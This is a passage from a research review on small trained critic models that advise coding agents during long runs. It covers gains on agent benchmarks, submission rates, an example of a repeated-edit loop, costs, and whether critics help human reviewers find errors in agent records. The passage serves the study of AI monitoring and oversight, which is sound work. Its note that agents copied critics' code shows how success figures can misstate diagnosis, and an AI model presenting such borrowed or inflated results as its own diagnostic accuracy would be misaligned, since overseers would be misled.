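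| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 37.6% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% | – |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% | – |

With the better of the two trained critics, the gains range from 5.6 to 16.0 points, and all six are statistically significant. They are slightly overstated, because the table reports the better result from checking every 5 or every 10 steps. The untrained critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 3.6 points, so advice from a small model doesn't always help. The agents were also fairly weak to begin with, so these results don't show how much a small critic would help an agent that already solves three quarters of the tasks.

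Part of the benefit came from getting agents to finish. Once an agent passes step 100 of the 150 allowed, the critic is also instructed to recommend submitting any useful work. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in 36.0% of its runs without a critic and 83.4% with the trained 8B critic. More frequent submission can't explain the gain for GPT-OSS-120B, which already submitted in 95.2% of its runs. With the trained 4B critic, it changed at least one of the right files in 75.8% of tasks, up from 57.4%, which suggests that the advice improved its search.

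In one run described by Gandhi and colleagues, an agent kept using a text-editing command that inserted another copy of the same method. The trained critic identified the repetition and the unsuitable tool, and its feedback directed the agent to rewrite the file another way. Ten steps later, the agent submitted a correct solution. Detecting a visible pattern like this in recent steps is easier than tracing a failure back to a mistaken belief a hundred steps earlier.

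A strong critic can also help by doing some of the agent's work. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, Qwen3-32B scored 40.6% when the critic could suggest concrete changes and 26.8% when it gave only general guidance. The agent copied more than 30% of its submitted lines from the critic in 23 of 50 runs with detailed advice every five steps, compared with 1 of 50 runs with general guidance. Higher success with a strong critic is therefore poor evidence that it found the agent's errors. None of these tests compares the critic's diagnosis with human labels, so they measure the value of advice, not of accurate localization.

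Small critics are cheap. Qwen3-Next-80B cost $0.08 per task alone, but $0.03 with the trained 8B critic, including the critic's own cost, because it needed fewer steps. With Claude Opus 4.6 advising instead, it cost $0.17 per task.

### Helping people review runs

The studies described here don't measure whether a critic helps people find errors in agent runs. The closest trials, both on shorter work, are the experiment by Saunders and colleagues on flaws in summaries and one in which McAleese and colleagues had contractors review model-written code with CriticGPT's help. The contractors and CriticGPT together caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers could quickly check comments on such short snippets, but checking a claim about step 73 of a 223-step run may mean reading much of the record.

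The annotators of TrajErrBench and AgentProcessBench worked with model suggestions, but neither team reports whether these saved time or made the labels more accurate. On the coding runs that Qi and colleagues had labelled, each model's suggestions matched only 31% to 56% of the final labels, so the annotators weren't just copying any one model.

A critic saves time if it is right more than roughly 14% of the time, under simple assumptions. Suppose finding the error unaided takes 35 minutes, about what LongRCA's annotators needed, and checking a suggested step takes 5. If the critic is right with probability p, the average time with its help is 5 + 35(1 − p) minutes, which is less than 35 when p is above 1/7. The average is about 31 minutes at 25% accuracy and 22.5 at 50%.

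The calculation assumes that reviewers can always tell a right suggestion from a wrong one, which is doubtful. A critic that misses the decisive error often names another real error, so a reviewer who checks the suggested step will find something wrong there. A trial would therefore need to record how often reviewers accept a wrong suggestion, as well as how long they take. It could assign the same failed runs at random to reviewers with and without a critic's suggestion, and plant some suggestions that name a real but harmless error.
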